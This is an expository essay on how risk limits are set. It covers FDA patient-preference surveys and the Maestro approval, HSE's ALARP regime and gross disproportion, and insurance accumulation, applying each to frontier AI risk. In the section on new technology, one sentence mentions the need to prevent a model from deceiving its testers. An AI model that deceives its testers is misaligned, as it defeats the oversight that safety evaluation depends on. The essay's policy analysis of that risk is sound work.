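The wording of such questions can change people's answers. The FDA cites an experiment in which more people chose surgery for lung cancer when told that 90 percent of patients survived it than when told that 10 percent died. It recommends giving risks as absolute numbers, rather than only in words such as "low" and "high", and giving respondents a tutorial and a quiz first. According to the FDA, the obesity researchers interviewed patients face to face while designing the survey and checked the answers rigorously. These steps can't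 remove the main weakness, which is that nobody in the survey had to undergo the operation they chose.

### Calculating the maximum acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of a harm that people would accept in exchange for a stated benefit. A patient should accept a device as long as the benefit is worth more than the harm multiplied by its probability, and the limit is the point at which the two are equal:

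maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit ÷ disvalue of the harm

Suppose a survey produces the following points, all of them invented.

- Each 1 percent of body weight lost for five years is worth 0.3 points, so a 10 percent loss is worth 3.
- The surgery, the diet and the minor side effects together cost 1 point.
- Each additional 1-in-1,000 chance of death costs 4 points, which is a rate of 4,000 points per death.

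The net benefit of a device that takes off 10 percent is 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the maximum acceptable chance of death is 2/4,000, or 1 in 2,000. The points cancel out in the division, so the scale the researchers use doesn't change the result.

The same numbers give the smallest acceptable benefit for a known risk. If a device has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing the patient, that risk counts as 4,000/10,000 = 0.4 points of harm. The surgery and other burdens add 1 point, for a total of 1.4, so the device must reduce body weight by at least 1.4/0.3, or about 4.7 percent.

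Patients' tolerance for risk can differ widely from the average. If a more cautious group dislikes the risk of death ten times as much as the average patient does, its limit for the first device is 2/40,000, or 1 in 20,000. The FDA's survey therefore grouped patients by their tolerance for risk. It also estimated the share who would prefer a device to no device.

The figure of 4,000 points describes how people react to small changes in a small risk, and it may not hold outside the range covered by the questions. For example, somebody who accepts a 1-in-2,000 chance of death for 2 points would not accept certain death for 4,000 points.

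In the real survey, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10 percent of their body weight and keep it off for five years. More cautious patients would want to lose more. An editorial by Talamini (2013), the surgeon who chaired the 2012 panel, cited an FDA survey in which obese patients would tolerate five times the risk of death if their weight loss rose from 5 to 20 percent. The acceptable risk therefore grew roughly in proportion to the weight loss, as the formula predicts if people value each pound about equally.

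### The Maestro approval

The Maestro system, an implant made by EnteroMedics, sends electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the stomach and the brain. FDA (2014) described it to an advisory panel as the first of its kind. Its main trial randomly assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham. Both groups also received regular counseling on diet and exercise.

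The Maestro Rechargeable System missed both of its main effectiveness targets. The FDA's evidence summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, defines success in terms of excess weight, the weight above a BMI of 25.

| Measure at 12 months | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excess weight lost, compared with the sham group | At least 10 points more | 8.5 points more (24.4% against 15.9%) |
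| Patients who lost at least 20% of excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients who lost at least 25% of excess weight | 45% | 38.3% |
| Patients with serious harm from the device, its implantation or the therapy | Under 15% | 3.7% |

Even including the complications of general surgery, the rate of serious harm was 8.6 percent, and nobody died. The FDA approved Maestro in January 2015. The company had requested approval for patients with a BMI of at least 40, or at least 35 with a related illness. The FDA added an upper limit of 45, the highest BMI the trial set out to study.

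Medtech Insight's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that the agency based its decision partly on the survey, and RTI, which helped to run the survey, says that no patient-preference study had affected the approval of a new device before. Approving a device that missed the regulator's own target could weaken every later target, but the 10-point margin was itself a judgment about how much weight loss matters to patients, and the survey was better evidence on that question. The FDA can't have designed the survey to justify approving Maestro, because it was already preparing one in May 2012, before the trial's patients had completed their first year.

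The survey supports Maestro less than it first appears to. The average patient in the trial had a BMI of 40.9, so excess weight made up about 39 percent of total weight. On that basis, the treated group lost roughly 9.5 percent of total body weight, close to the 10 percent that risk-tolerant patients wanted in exchange for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. But the sham group lost about 6.2 percent, which leaves only about 3.3 percent attributable to the device. The survey's benchmark was also a loss lasting five years, while the trial had 18 months of data at approval. And a trial with 233 implanted patients is too small to show that the risk of death is close to as low as 1 in 10,000.

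Under the 2012 scheme, Maestro might have counted as a high-risk device, because about 5 percent of treated patients needed another operation on the implant within a year and the Level 2 limit for hospitalization with surgery was 1 percent. By 2019, FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices* listed Maestro as no longer commercially distributed.

The FDA's guidance of March 2026 replaces the three levels with four categories of benefit. The categories divide at a loss of 5 percent of total body weight beyond the control group's loss, and at 12 months of use. By the rough calculation above, Maestro would fall into "limited weight loss", the category for a benefit of 2 to 5 percent that lasts a year or more. For each category, a chart shows whether the observed rate of each severity of harm is favorable, uncertain or unfavorable, and the device's overall grade is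 the worst of these. In the FDA's examples, a six-month device with a 3 percent benefit is graded unfavorable because 1 percent of patients had harms of the second-highest severity. A one-year device with a 10 percent benefit gets the better grade of uncertain, even though 2 percent of its patients had such harms.

The charts aid judgment but don't determine the outcome. The FDA says it based them on the 2012 panel, outside experts and public comments. Patient preferences remain among the additional considerations, so even the agency that pioneered surveys of them still leaves it mostly to professionals to decide how much harm a benefit justifies.

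*Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* found five completed FDA decisions that included preference data, and attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design the studies. Other regulators have gone less far. In *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, European regulators said that companies rarely submit such studies and that agencies don't consider them systematically. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of choice experiment to inform FDA decisions about artificial limbs.

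### Software that changes after approval

A heart valve stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain AI software every month. Reviewing every update would delay improvements for patients, but if the FDA reviewed none, its original judgment would soon apply only to an outdated version of the software.

Congress authorized predetermined change control plans for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance on using them for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one, and the device has to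 keep its intended use.

The benefit-risk method can set the standard an update must meet. For example, software that looks for strokes in brain scans might be given 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a stroke.

| | Strokes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| Update | 94 of 100 | 72 of 900 |

The update finds 4 more strokes and raises 27 more false alarms. It is an improvement only if missing a stroke is more than about 7 times (27/4) as bad as a false alarm. A company that sets this ratio in its plan can't adjust it later to suit a version it has just trained.

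Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the law requires the manufacturer of the new device to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version updated since. The baseline therefore can't shift as it can when each AI model is compared with the previous one.

Standards bodies have kept the procedure in ISO 14971 and added advice on how to apply it. In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation and its British counterpart, BSI, published guidance on machine learning. It adds hazards for manufacturers to consider, such as training data that leave out some groups of patients, performance that declines as hospitals change their equipment, and doctors who trust the software too much.

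### General-purpose AI

All of this depends on the device's intended use. The manufacturer needs it to know which hazards to look for, the FDA to know which benefit to measure, and the survey designers to know which trade-off to present. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may help a student with algebra, a hospital with its records and a criminal with a break-in, and its developer can't list the hazards of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

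Developers could still apply the method to one use at a time. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain bears the risk of a wrong answer and gets the benefit of a right one, much like a patient. A developer could measure both against a comparison group and survey users about the tradeoff. Without a comparison group, it is easy to overstate the benefit. In the Maestro trial, patients with a sham device lost about two-thirds as much weight as those with a working one. Anthropic has promised to explain in some circumstances whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and a device regulator would expect such an explanation to include a measured benefit.

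The method fails when the harm falls on people other than those who benefit. In the invented example, a patient with a net benefit of 2 points would accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of death. If a million such patients receive the device, about 500 will die, all of whom had agreed to the risk. If a million people each gain the same 2 points from an AI service, the deaths could instead occur among strangers who had not agreed to the risk, for example because a few users build weapons.

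- Adding up everyone's points: 2,000,000/4,000 = 500 acceptable deaths.
- Asking each stranger, who gains nothing: 0/4,000 = an acceptable risk of zero.

Neither answer is acceptable. The first lets users risk other people's lives for their own benefit, and it assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's, which a choice survey can't establish. The second would prohibit almost everything, even delivery vans, because they sometimes kill pedestrians who aren't customers. Societies tolerate such risks partly because most people are pedestrians on one day and customers on another, and because courts can make a careless driver pay. It is much less clear that people who never use AI get a similar bargain, and the calculation becomes even stranger if the possible harm is human extinction and the benefit is economic growth.

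### Surveys and panels in place of consent

One reply is that surveys and public panels can stand in for consent. Researchers can't get consent from eight billion people, but they can ask a representative sample what risks from AI they would accept and for what benefits. Governments already impose risks on people who haven't individually agreed to them, and a well-run survey would be better evidence of what those people want than a company's guess. *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment* makes a similar case in medicine, where measuring patients' preferences lets officials compare their own risk tolerance with that of patients.

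The obesity survey helped the FDA decide whether to allow Maestro on the market, but it didn't replace patients' consent. Each patient could still refuse the device after talking to a surgeon, whereas a bystander to an AI disaster has no chance to refuse the risk.

Disagreement about acceptable risk is much harder to handle when an AI model endangers everyone than when patients can decline a medical device. Suppose that 60 percent of people would accept a 1-in-2,000 risk and 40 percent would accept only 1 in 20,000. A regulator can approve a device at the higher risk, and the cautious 40 percent can decline to use it. But the model exposes everyone to the same level of risk, whatever they would accept. If the majority decides, the minority faces ten times the risk it would accept, and if the most cautious person decides, no one can release anything.

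Sampling is also harder for AI. The FDA accepts preference data from abroad only if they apply to American patients, because people in different circumstances weigh benefits and risks differently. By the same reasoning, a survey of Americans is weak evidence of what people in Indonesia or Nigeria would accept from a model built in California. People also struggle with risks of 1 in 1,000, even after a tutorial, and AI developers would need answers about much smaller ones. Even a perfect survey would only show how much risk people accept, so someone would still have to estimate how much risk a model poses.

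Public panels, in which a few dozen citizens question experts for several days, handle some of this better. Members have time to understand small probabilities, and they can discuss whether it is fair to expose people who gain nothing, which a choice between two hypothetical products leaves out. But the panels have limited authority, because the organizers choose the members and the experts, and a few dozen people can't bind everyone else. The FDA has patient representatives on its device panels but gives them no vote, and the agency makes the final decision. An AI company that convened its own panel would have a weaker claim than the FDA to act on the result, because the company profits from the release and isn't accountable to voters.

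## Limits and gross disproportion in the ALARP regime

Unlike a patient who can refuse an implant, the neighbors of a chemical plant bear its risks whether or not they gain anything from it. British law puts the duty to protect them on whoever creates the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the resulting level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same test under either name. HSE has also published upper limits on risk, so a company must stay below the limit and then keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

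### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. It told the mine's owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), quotes this passage.

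In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under Edwards, it must adopt the measure even if the costs are somewhat higher than the benefits, and if it wants to refuse, it must prove that the costs are grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most decisions fall between these extremes, and the courts have never said what ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate.

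### From Sizewell B to national limits

The test in Edwards sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous plant could pass if every remaining safety measure were ruinously expensive. The Sizewell B inquiry led to the numerical limits that closed this gap. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of nuclear risk, which required the public to know what the risks were. Many experts at the time thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the general public to understand, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE published the first version of this document in 1988, invited comments, and revised it after the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point had examined it.

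HSE deliberately chose the word "tolerable" over "acceptable", which would imply that people are content to leave a risk roughly as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further when that becomes possible.

HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. The limit for the public was ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was about the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. HSE set the level that hardly anyone worries about at 1 in a million, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

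HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this framework from nuclear power to all hazards HSE regulates. The figures are individual risks of death per year.

| Band | Workers | Public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Take every further measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate |
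| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep up good practice, and take any further measure that is reasonably practicable |

The upper limit gives each person minimum protection, however much others gain from the activity. Costs and benefits matter mainly below that limit. This partly addresses the problem with bystanders, because a company can't justify a 1-in-100 risk to its neighbors by pointing to a large benefit for its customers.

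The upper limits are loose, however, and HSE writes that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in work accidents, so a site that barely met the limit for workers would have been about twenty times as dangerous as the average in one of the more dangerous industries. Michael Barnes, the inspector at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit for the public of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because new designs could meet it. A regulator can therefore set a stricter standard for new technology without declaring every older plant intolerable.

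### Accidents that kill fifty or more

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. An accident that could kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

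An appendix to the 1992 document gave the just-tolerable risk at Canvey as 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000. The 2001 criterion has the same frequency but only 50 deaths, which makes it ten times stricter. Anyone who uses the Canvey precedent should say which version they mean.

In guidance for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE covered accidents of other sizes by assuming that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The number of deaths multiplied by the permitted frequency is therefore always 0.01, as it is for 50 deaths at 1/5,000.

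- 20 deaths or more: 0.01/20 = 1 in 2,000 per year.
- 500 deaths or more: 0.01/500 = 1 in 50,000 per year.
- 10,000 deaths or more: 0.01/10,000 = 1 in 1 million per year.

The same guidance put the start of the broadly acceptable region a hundred times lower. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to AI therefore requires further argument, though it is one of the few societal limits with a record of public debate.

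HSE also enforced the societal criterion less strictly than the individual limits. According to the withdrawn guidance, its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It asked companies to take low-cost measures voluntarily and to make larger improvements when they replaced old equipment. This matters for AI because a rare catastrophe spread over a whole population is almost entirely a societal risk.

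Public feeling can also lead to stricter rules than a cost-benefit calculation would support. Four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, and the government introduced licensing for commercial adventure activities three years later, even though the historic risk of death was low. Demands for train protection after rail crashes put similar pressure on the cost-benefit test.

### How a company makes an ALARP decision

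A company starts with good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law for a given hazard. These appear in official codes, technical standards and guidance from trade bodies. Whatever its own risk estimate, the company must follow them or do something at least as effective, and it can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. For most ordinary hazards, it needs no further analysis, because HSE considers that cost and risk were already balanced when the practice was agreed.

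If good practice isn't enough, the company lists further measures. The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites gave operators two questions to answer, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An engineer can answer the first without probabilities, by walking around a plant and noting that the company could store less chlorine, move the control room or fit a second valve. The company must then adopt every measure or combination of measures that is reasonably practicable, and can't choose a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper.

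Next, the company works out the cost of each measure. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, lets the company count the costs of installation, training, operation and maintenance, and any business lost while the plant is shut down to fit the measure. The company must subtract any savings, such as avoided damage to its own equipment, and it may not use the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do. HSE also excludes the company's ability to pay, because otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one.

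The company then values the harm it would avert. In 2001, HSE used about £1 million for preventing one death, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes. The figure is the combined value of many small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to cut their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. Adjusted for inflation, the 2001 figure is about £2.5 million in UKOPA's 2026 guide, which treats it as a minimum.

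Finally, the company applies a disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit a safety measure's cost must be before the company can refuse it. HSE has no formula for this factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards, suggests at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable one. UKOPA recommends 10 for pipelines unless a company has already set its own figure. In slides for an earlier meeting, UKOPA (2006) said the factor is rarely more than about 30.

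Economists have a reasonable objection to any disproportion factor above 1. If a company must spend £25 million to prevent one expected death, and the same money could prevent ten deaths on the roads, the rule seems to save nine fewer lives than the money could. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, set out to resolve this apparent conflict with conventional cost-benefit analysis. In practice, though, a chemical company that avoids a safety cost is unlikely to spend the money on safer roads. The factor also offsets a bias in the cost estimates, which usually come from the company that wants to refuse the measure. In its 1992 document, HSE warned that such estimates "may well be exaggerated".

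### A chemical plant explosion

Suppose that a plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 20 people, and that it will run for 25 years. At £2.5 million per death:

- Expected deaths over the plant's life: 20 × 1/100,000 × 25 = 0.005.
- Value of preventing them: 0.005 × £2.5 million = £12,500.
- Justified spending with a factor of 10: £125,000.

The draft checklist works through a similar case with older prices. It values a death at £1.25 million and adds 40 major and 200 minor injuries, for a total benefit of £8,200. A factor of 10 then gives £82,000 as the most that the company might reasonably have to spend to remove the risk entirely. This sum is small for an explosion that could kill 20 people because the explosion has only a 1-in-4,000 chance of happening in 25 years.

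Few measures remove a risk completely. In a hypothetical example, automatic gas detectors would cost £60,000 over a plant's life and prevent 80 percent of explosions, while a blast wall would cost £400,000 and prevent 90 percent of the deaths from explosions.

| Measure | Cost | Value of deaths prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors | £60,000 | £10,000 | 6 |
| Blast wall | £400,000 | £11,250 | About 36 |

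With a factor of 10, the company must fit the detectors but may refuse the wall, while a factor of 2 lets it refuse both. Either factor is arguable here. On the societal line described above, an accident that kills 20 becomes broadly acceptable below 1 in 200,000 per year. The plant's risk is only twice that, which favors a low factor. But the draft checklist used 10 for the explosion it considered because of the scale of the consequences, and a company that wanted a smaller factor would have to justify it.

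Discounting matters less, because the 1.5 percent annual rate that HSE allows for future safety benefits only reduces 25 years of benefit to the equivalent of about 21. HSE recommends 3.5 percent for costs, so future safety benefits lose less of their value than future costs do.

### An AI harm that kills ten thousand

Suppose an AI model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 per year, compared with 0.0002 per year for the chemical plant. Preventing that one expected death is worth £2.5 million a year, so with a factor of 10 the developer should spend up to £25 million a year to eliminate the risk.

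That conclusion depends almost entirely on the probability. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from records of many similar valves, though HSE tells its inspectors that the uncertainty in accident frequencies may still be a factor of ten or more. Nobody has comparable records for attacks that use AI. If the true probability could be a hundred times lower or higher than the estimate, the justified spending could also be much lower or higher.

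| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing them | Justified spending per year, with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | £25,000 | £250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £2.5 million | £25 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | £250 million | £2.5 billion |

The lowest figure would pay for one or two engineers, and the highest for a large research institute. Whether the disproportion factor should be 3 or 10 matters little compared with this range.

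Under the ALARP regime, uncertainty counts against a company that wants to refuse a measure. The draft checklist gives the example of inputs that could be wrong by a factor of 3. Unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value, a cost-to-benefit ratio above the disproportion factor but less than 3 times that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse. Suppose a safeguard against the AI attack costs £100 million a year, which is 40 times the central estimate of its benefit. A developer that ignored the uncertainty could refuse it. But if the probability of the attack could be a hundred times higher, the cost would have to exceed £2.5 billion a year for the refusal to be convincing.

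When nobody can estimate the likelihood at all, HSE's 2001 document recommends concentrating on the consequences and, at the extreme, assuming that the event will happen. For the AI attack, that assumption would make prevention worth £25 billion (10,000 × £2.5 million) even before applying the disproportion factor. This would justify almost any measure, including never releasing the model. The rule is sensible for a chemical store whose owner can move it away from a school, but it gives an AI developer no point at which to stop adding precautions. For the most severe harms, even putting a price on the loss becomes doubtful.

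A more basic problem is that the developer may not have been entitled to make this calculation, because an ALARP analysis applies only to risks below the upper limit. In a country of 70 million people, one expected death per year is an average individual risk of 1 in 70 million, far inside the broadly acceptable region. But on the extended societal line, an event that kills 10,000 people must have a yearly chance of no more than 1 in a million, and the event in this example is a hundred times more likely than that. If that line applied to AI, the developer would have to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and £25 million a year would not be enough if the risk stayed above the limit.

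An organization that borrows only the cost-benefit half of ALARP will get the wrong answer for rare catastrophes, and one that checks only individual risk will conclude that it barely needs to act. An organization therefore has to set a societal limit first. HSE's nuclear work also suggests that this limit should account for other developers. In 1992 HSE noted that the risk from all reactors combined is what matters, since any of them could have the accident. But it found it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors the country could tolerate, and ended up applying a limit to each plant. Ten developers that each just meet a limit of 1 in a million would together create a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

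### Limits misread as targets

Published limits are easy to misuse. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a 2018 paper by the British risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes companies that misapply HSE's figures. HSE's limit for an individual covers all the hazards that person faces from the site, but engineers often assess one accident scenario at a time. If a worker is exposed to 20 scenarios and the company allows each a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing the worker, the total risk could reach 1 in 50 a year.

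Other companies confuse individual and societal risk. The limit for an individual doesn't change with the number of people exposed, but Stanley and colleagues have seen companies reason that if one person may face a risk of 1 in 100,000, then ten people may each face only 1 in a million. These errors can leave a company with too little protection or lead it to pay for an expensive safety system it doesn't need.

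A company can also treat the limit as the goal and stop improving once it gets there. HSE had addressed this problem before the consultants wrote. In the 1992 document, it said employers must do better than the fixed limit where they reasonably can and may "not just … stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". In 2001, it added that its figures were "merely guidelines" and that people should interpret them with common sense.

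The reply is right about the law, but the practical problem remains. An engineer deciding how reliable a shutdown system must be needs a number and will use whatever is available. Stanley and colleagues therefore propose separate targets for single scenarios, derived from the overall limits. An AI developer with separate teams for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would face the same difficulty. If it publishes only a total limit, each team may accept risk up to that total.

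### New technology and good practice

In *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE says its ALARP guidance is for unusual activities where good practice is "not yet established" and for activities that could cause a disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Under HSE's procedure, a company should follow existing good practice as far as it applies, then ask what else it could do, and adopt those further measures unless it can show gross disproportion. An AI developer could borrow a good deal from ordinary computer security, such as limits on who can copy a model, but would find much less existing practice for preventing a model from deceiving its testers.

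Rival companies' practices are a poor guide to what is reasonably practicable. HSE warns its staff against assuming that a high standard is reasonably practicable because a few employers have adopted it. A regulator first has to evaluate and recognize the practice. This stops one rich company from setting the legal standard for everyone, but it also means that a safeguard used by a single careful AI developer doesn't automatically bind the others. Treating the industry's average as good practice would be worse, because the published safety frameworks contain so little about acceptable risk.

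Good practice also goes out of date. HSE expects companies to review their precautions as knowledge and technology change, but it accepts that upgrading an old plant to modern standards may cost too much. AI developers have a stronger reason to add safeguards early. They can add more later to a model that runs on their own computers, but once they publish a model for download, they can't make users install them.

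### When delay is one of the measures

An AI developer can nearly always take the further measure of waiting, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it paused the general release of new advanced models. The Edwards test covers delay because the court counted time as a sacrifice, along with money and trouble. But a delay reduces later risk only if somebody uses the time, for example to finish tests, build safeguards or repair the software that attackers would target.

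The cost of waiting depends on whether the company loses sales or merely makes them later. The draft checklist gives the example of an oil platform that stops production for safety work. The oil is still in the ground, so the company may count the interest on delayed income and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil. A late AI model may lose sales altogether, because a newer model may replace it on the same date whether or not its release was delayed.

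A hypothetical model would earn £100 million in profit each quarter for two years and create the same 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. Three months of extra work would halve that risk. This comparison leaves out the cost of the work and the upper limit, which the model's risk might exceed anyway.

- Sales made later: the model still runs for two years, at half the risk. The delay prevents 2 × 0.5 = 1 expected death, which justifies spending £25 million with a factor of 10. The cost is three months' interest on £800 million, or £7 million at 3.5 percent a year. The company must wait.
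- Sales lost: the model runs for only 21 months. The delay prevents 0.25 expected deaths while the model is off the market and 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 afterward, which justifies about £28 million. The cost is £100 million. The company may refuse to wait.

Competition therefore makes delay look less reasonably practicable without making the model safer. If every developer had to wait the same three months, more sales would be postponed rather than lost to rivals, so the delay would cost each developer less. This is a good argument for setting such requirements across the industry. The answer also depends heavily on the estimated probability of the attack. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the company would have to wait even in the second case.

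ALARP is strict about a developer's most common defense, that users will switch to a less careful competitor. On the railways, higher fares might similarly push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. HSE does not expect a railway operator to take this into account, because the operator can't control how people travel, but thinks it "quite proper for Government" to consider such effects. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't refuse a safeguard because of what its rivals might do, though a government that set rules for all of them could consider it. A weakness of this approach is that in AI, unlike on the railways, the shift to a competitor might be the largest effect of one company's decision to wait.

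The test also leaves out people who would have benefited from a product that a safety measure delays. Under the draft checklist, a company may count only its own costs, not the public's. This hardly matters for a second valve at a chemical plant. But if a delayed model would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner, patients could die because of the delay, and the company would not count their deaths as a cost. A medical device regulator, by contrast, would treat the benefit to patients as central to the decision. A government that applied ALARP to AI would need to weigh these losses itself when deciding what to require.

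Someone also has to check the company's analysis. A British nuclear operator needs a license before construction can begin, and it must get the inspectors' consent to restart a reactor after each periodic shutdown. The inspectors can reject the operator's list of measures, its cost estimates or its choice of disproportion factor. If no one reviewed an AI developer's ALARP analysis, the developer could omit the expensive measures, count every day of delay as lost income and pick a factor of 2.

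Even with this supervision, HSE's nuclear inspectors reported in 1992 that they had found only limited use for numerical cost-benefit analysis in judging reactor designs. A main reason was that the probability of rare, severe accidents is hard to estimate. AI developers should expect their estimates to be worse, because reactors have a fixed design and known components. Developers can still answer the two questions for chemical plants. A developer could publish the safeguards it considered, including a delay, and explain why it rejected each one. An outsider could then check the list for missing measures and weak excuses without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

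## Insurance underwriting and the problem of correlated losses

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and customers if they overestimate it, so they have a better reason to estimate it accurately than a developer judging its own product. But insurers don't decide how much harm the public should tolerate. An underwriter, the person who decides which risks an insurer takes on, may accept a very dangerous activity as long as the premium is high enough and the insurer can survive the claims.

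### How an underwriter prices a risk

An underwriter starts with the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected yearly loss is $10,000 per client, or $10 million for the whole portfolio.

An insurer that charged only $10,000 would soon fail, because it has to pay its staff and claims exceed the average in many years. The underwriter therefore adds the cost of running the business, say $3,000 per client, and a charge for capital, which is money that investors put at risk so that the insurer can pay claims in a bad year. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The rule applies to the insurer's whole business, but the same calculation works for one portfolio.

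If the clients' losses are independent, a one-in-200 year has about 19 losses, which cost $19 million. Premiums already cover the expected $10 million, so investors must supply the other $9 million. If they want a 10 percent annual return for risking it, the insurer has to earn them $900,000 a year, or $900 per client.

- Expected loss: $10,000
- Running costs: $3,000
- Charge for capital: $900
- Premium: $13,900

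Underwriters also cap the payout, because the worst-case loss on an unlimited policy can't be calculated. They exclude causes of loss that nobody can price. War is a common exclusion, since a single war can destroy thousands of insured buildings.

The one-in-200 rule is itself a risk tolerance. It specifies a harm, a period and a maximum probability, and a regulator enforces it. However, the harm is the insurer's failure to pay its claims. The rule does not limit how many people the insured companies may hurt, and a one-in-200 yearly chance of disaster would be far too high for an airliner or a chemical plant.

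### The same portfolio with a shared fault

The charge for capital is low only because the losses are independent. A fire at one client's office doesn't make a fire in another city more likely, so higher losses from some clients are mostly offset by lower losses from others. This offsetting improves as the insurer adds clients. With 100,000 such clients, losses in a one-in-200 year would be only about 8 percent higher than in an average year.

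Suppose instead that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and that the only danger is a 1 percent yearly chance of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. Each client faces the same risk as before, and the expected loss is still $10 million (1% × $1 billion). But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Because a $1 billion loss is likely more often than once in 200 years, the insurer has to be able to pay it in full. Investors must supply $990 million of that, and their 10 percent return adds $99,000 to each premium, for a total of $112,000. Over nine years, a client would pay more than $1 million in premiums to insure against a $1 million loss expected once a century.

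Insurers call this problem accumulation, meaning many insured losses from one cause at one time. It is hardest to notice when it is a small part of the risk. In a third version of the portfolio, each client has a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that hits every client.

| | All losses independent | One shared fault | 0.9% independent, 0.1% shared |
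|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion | $18 million |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $20 million | $1 billion | $215 million |

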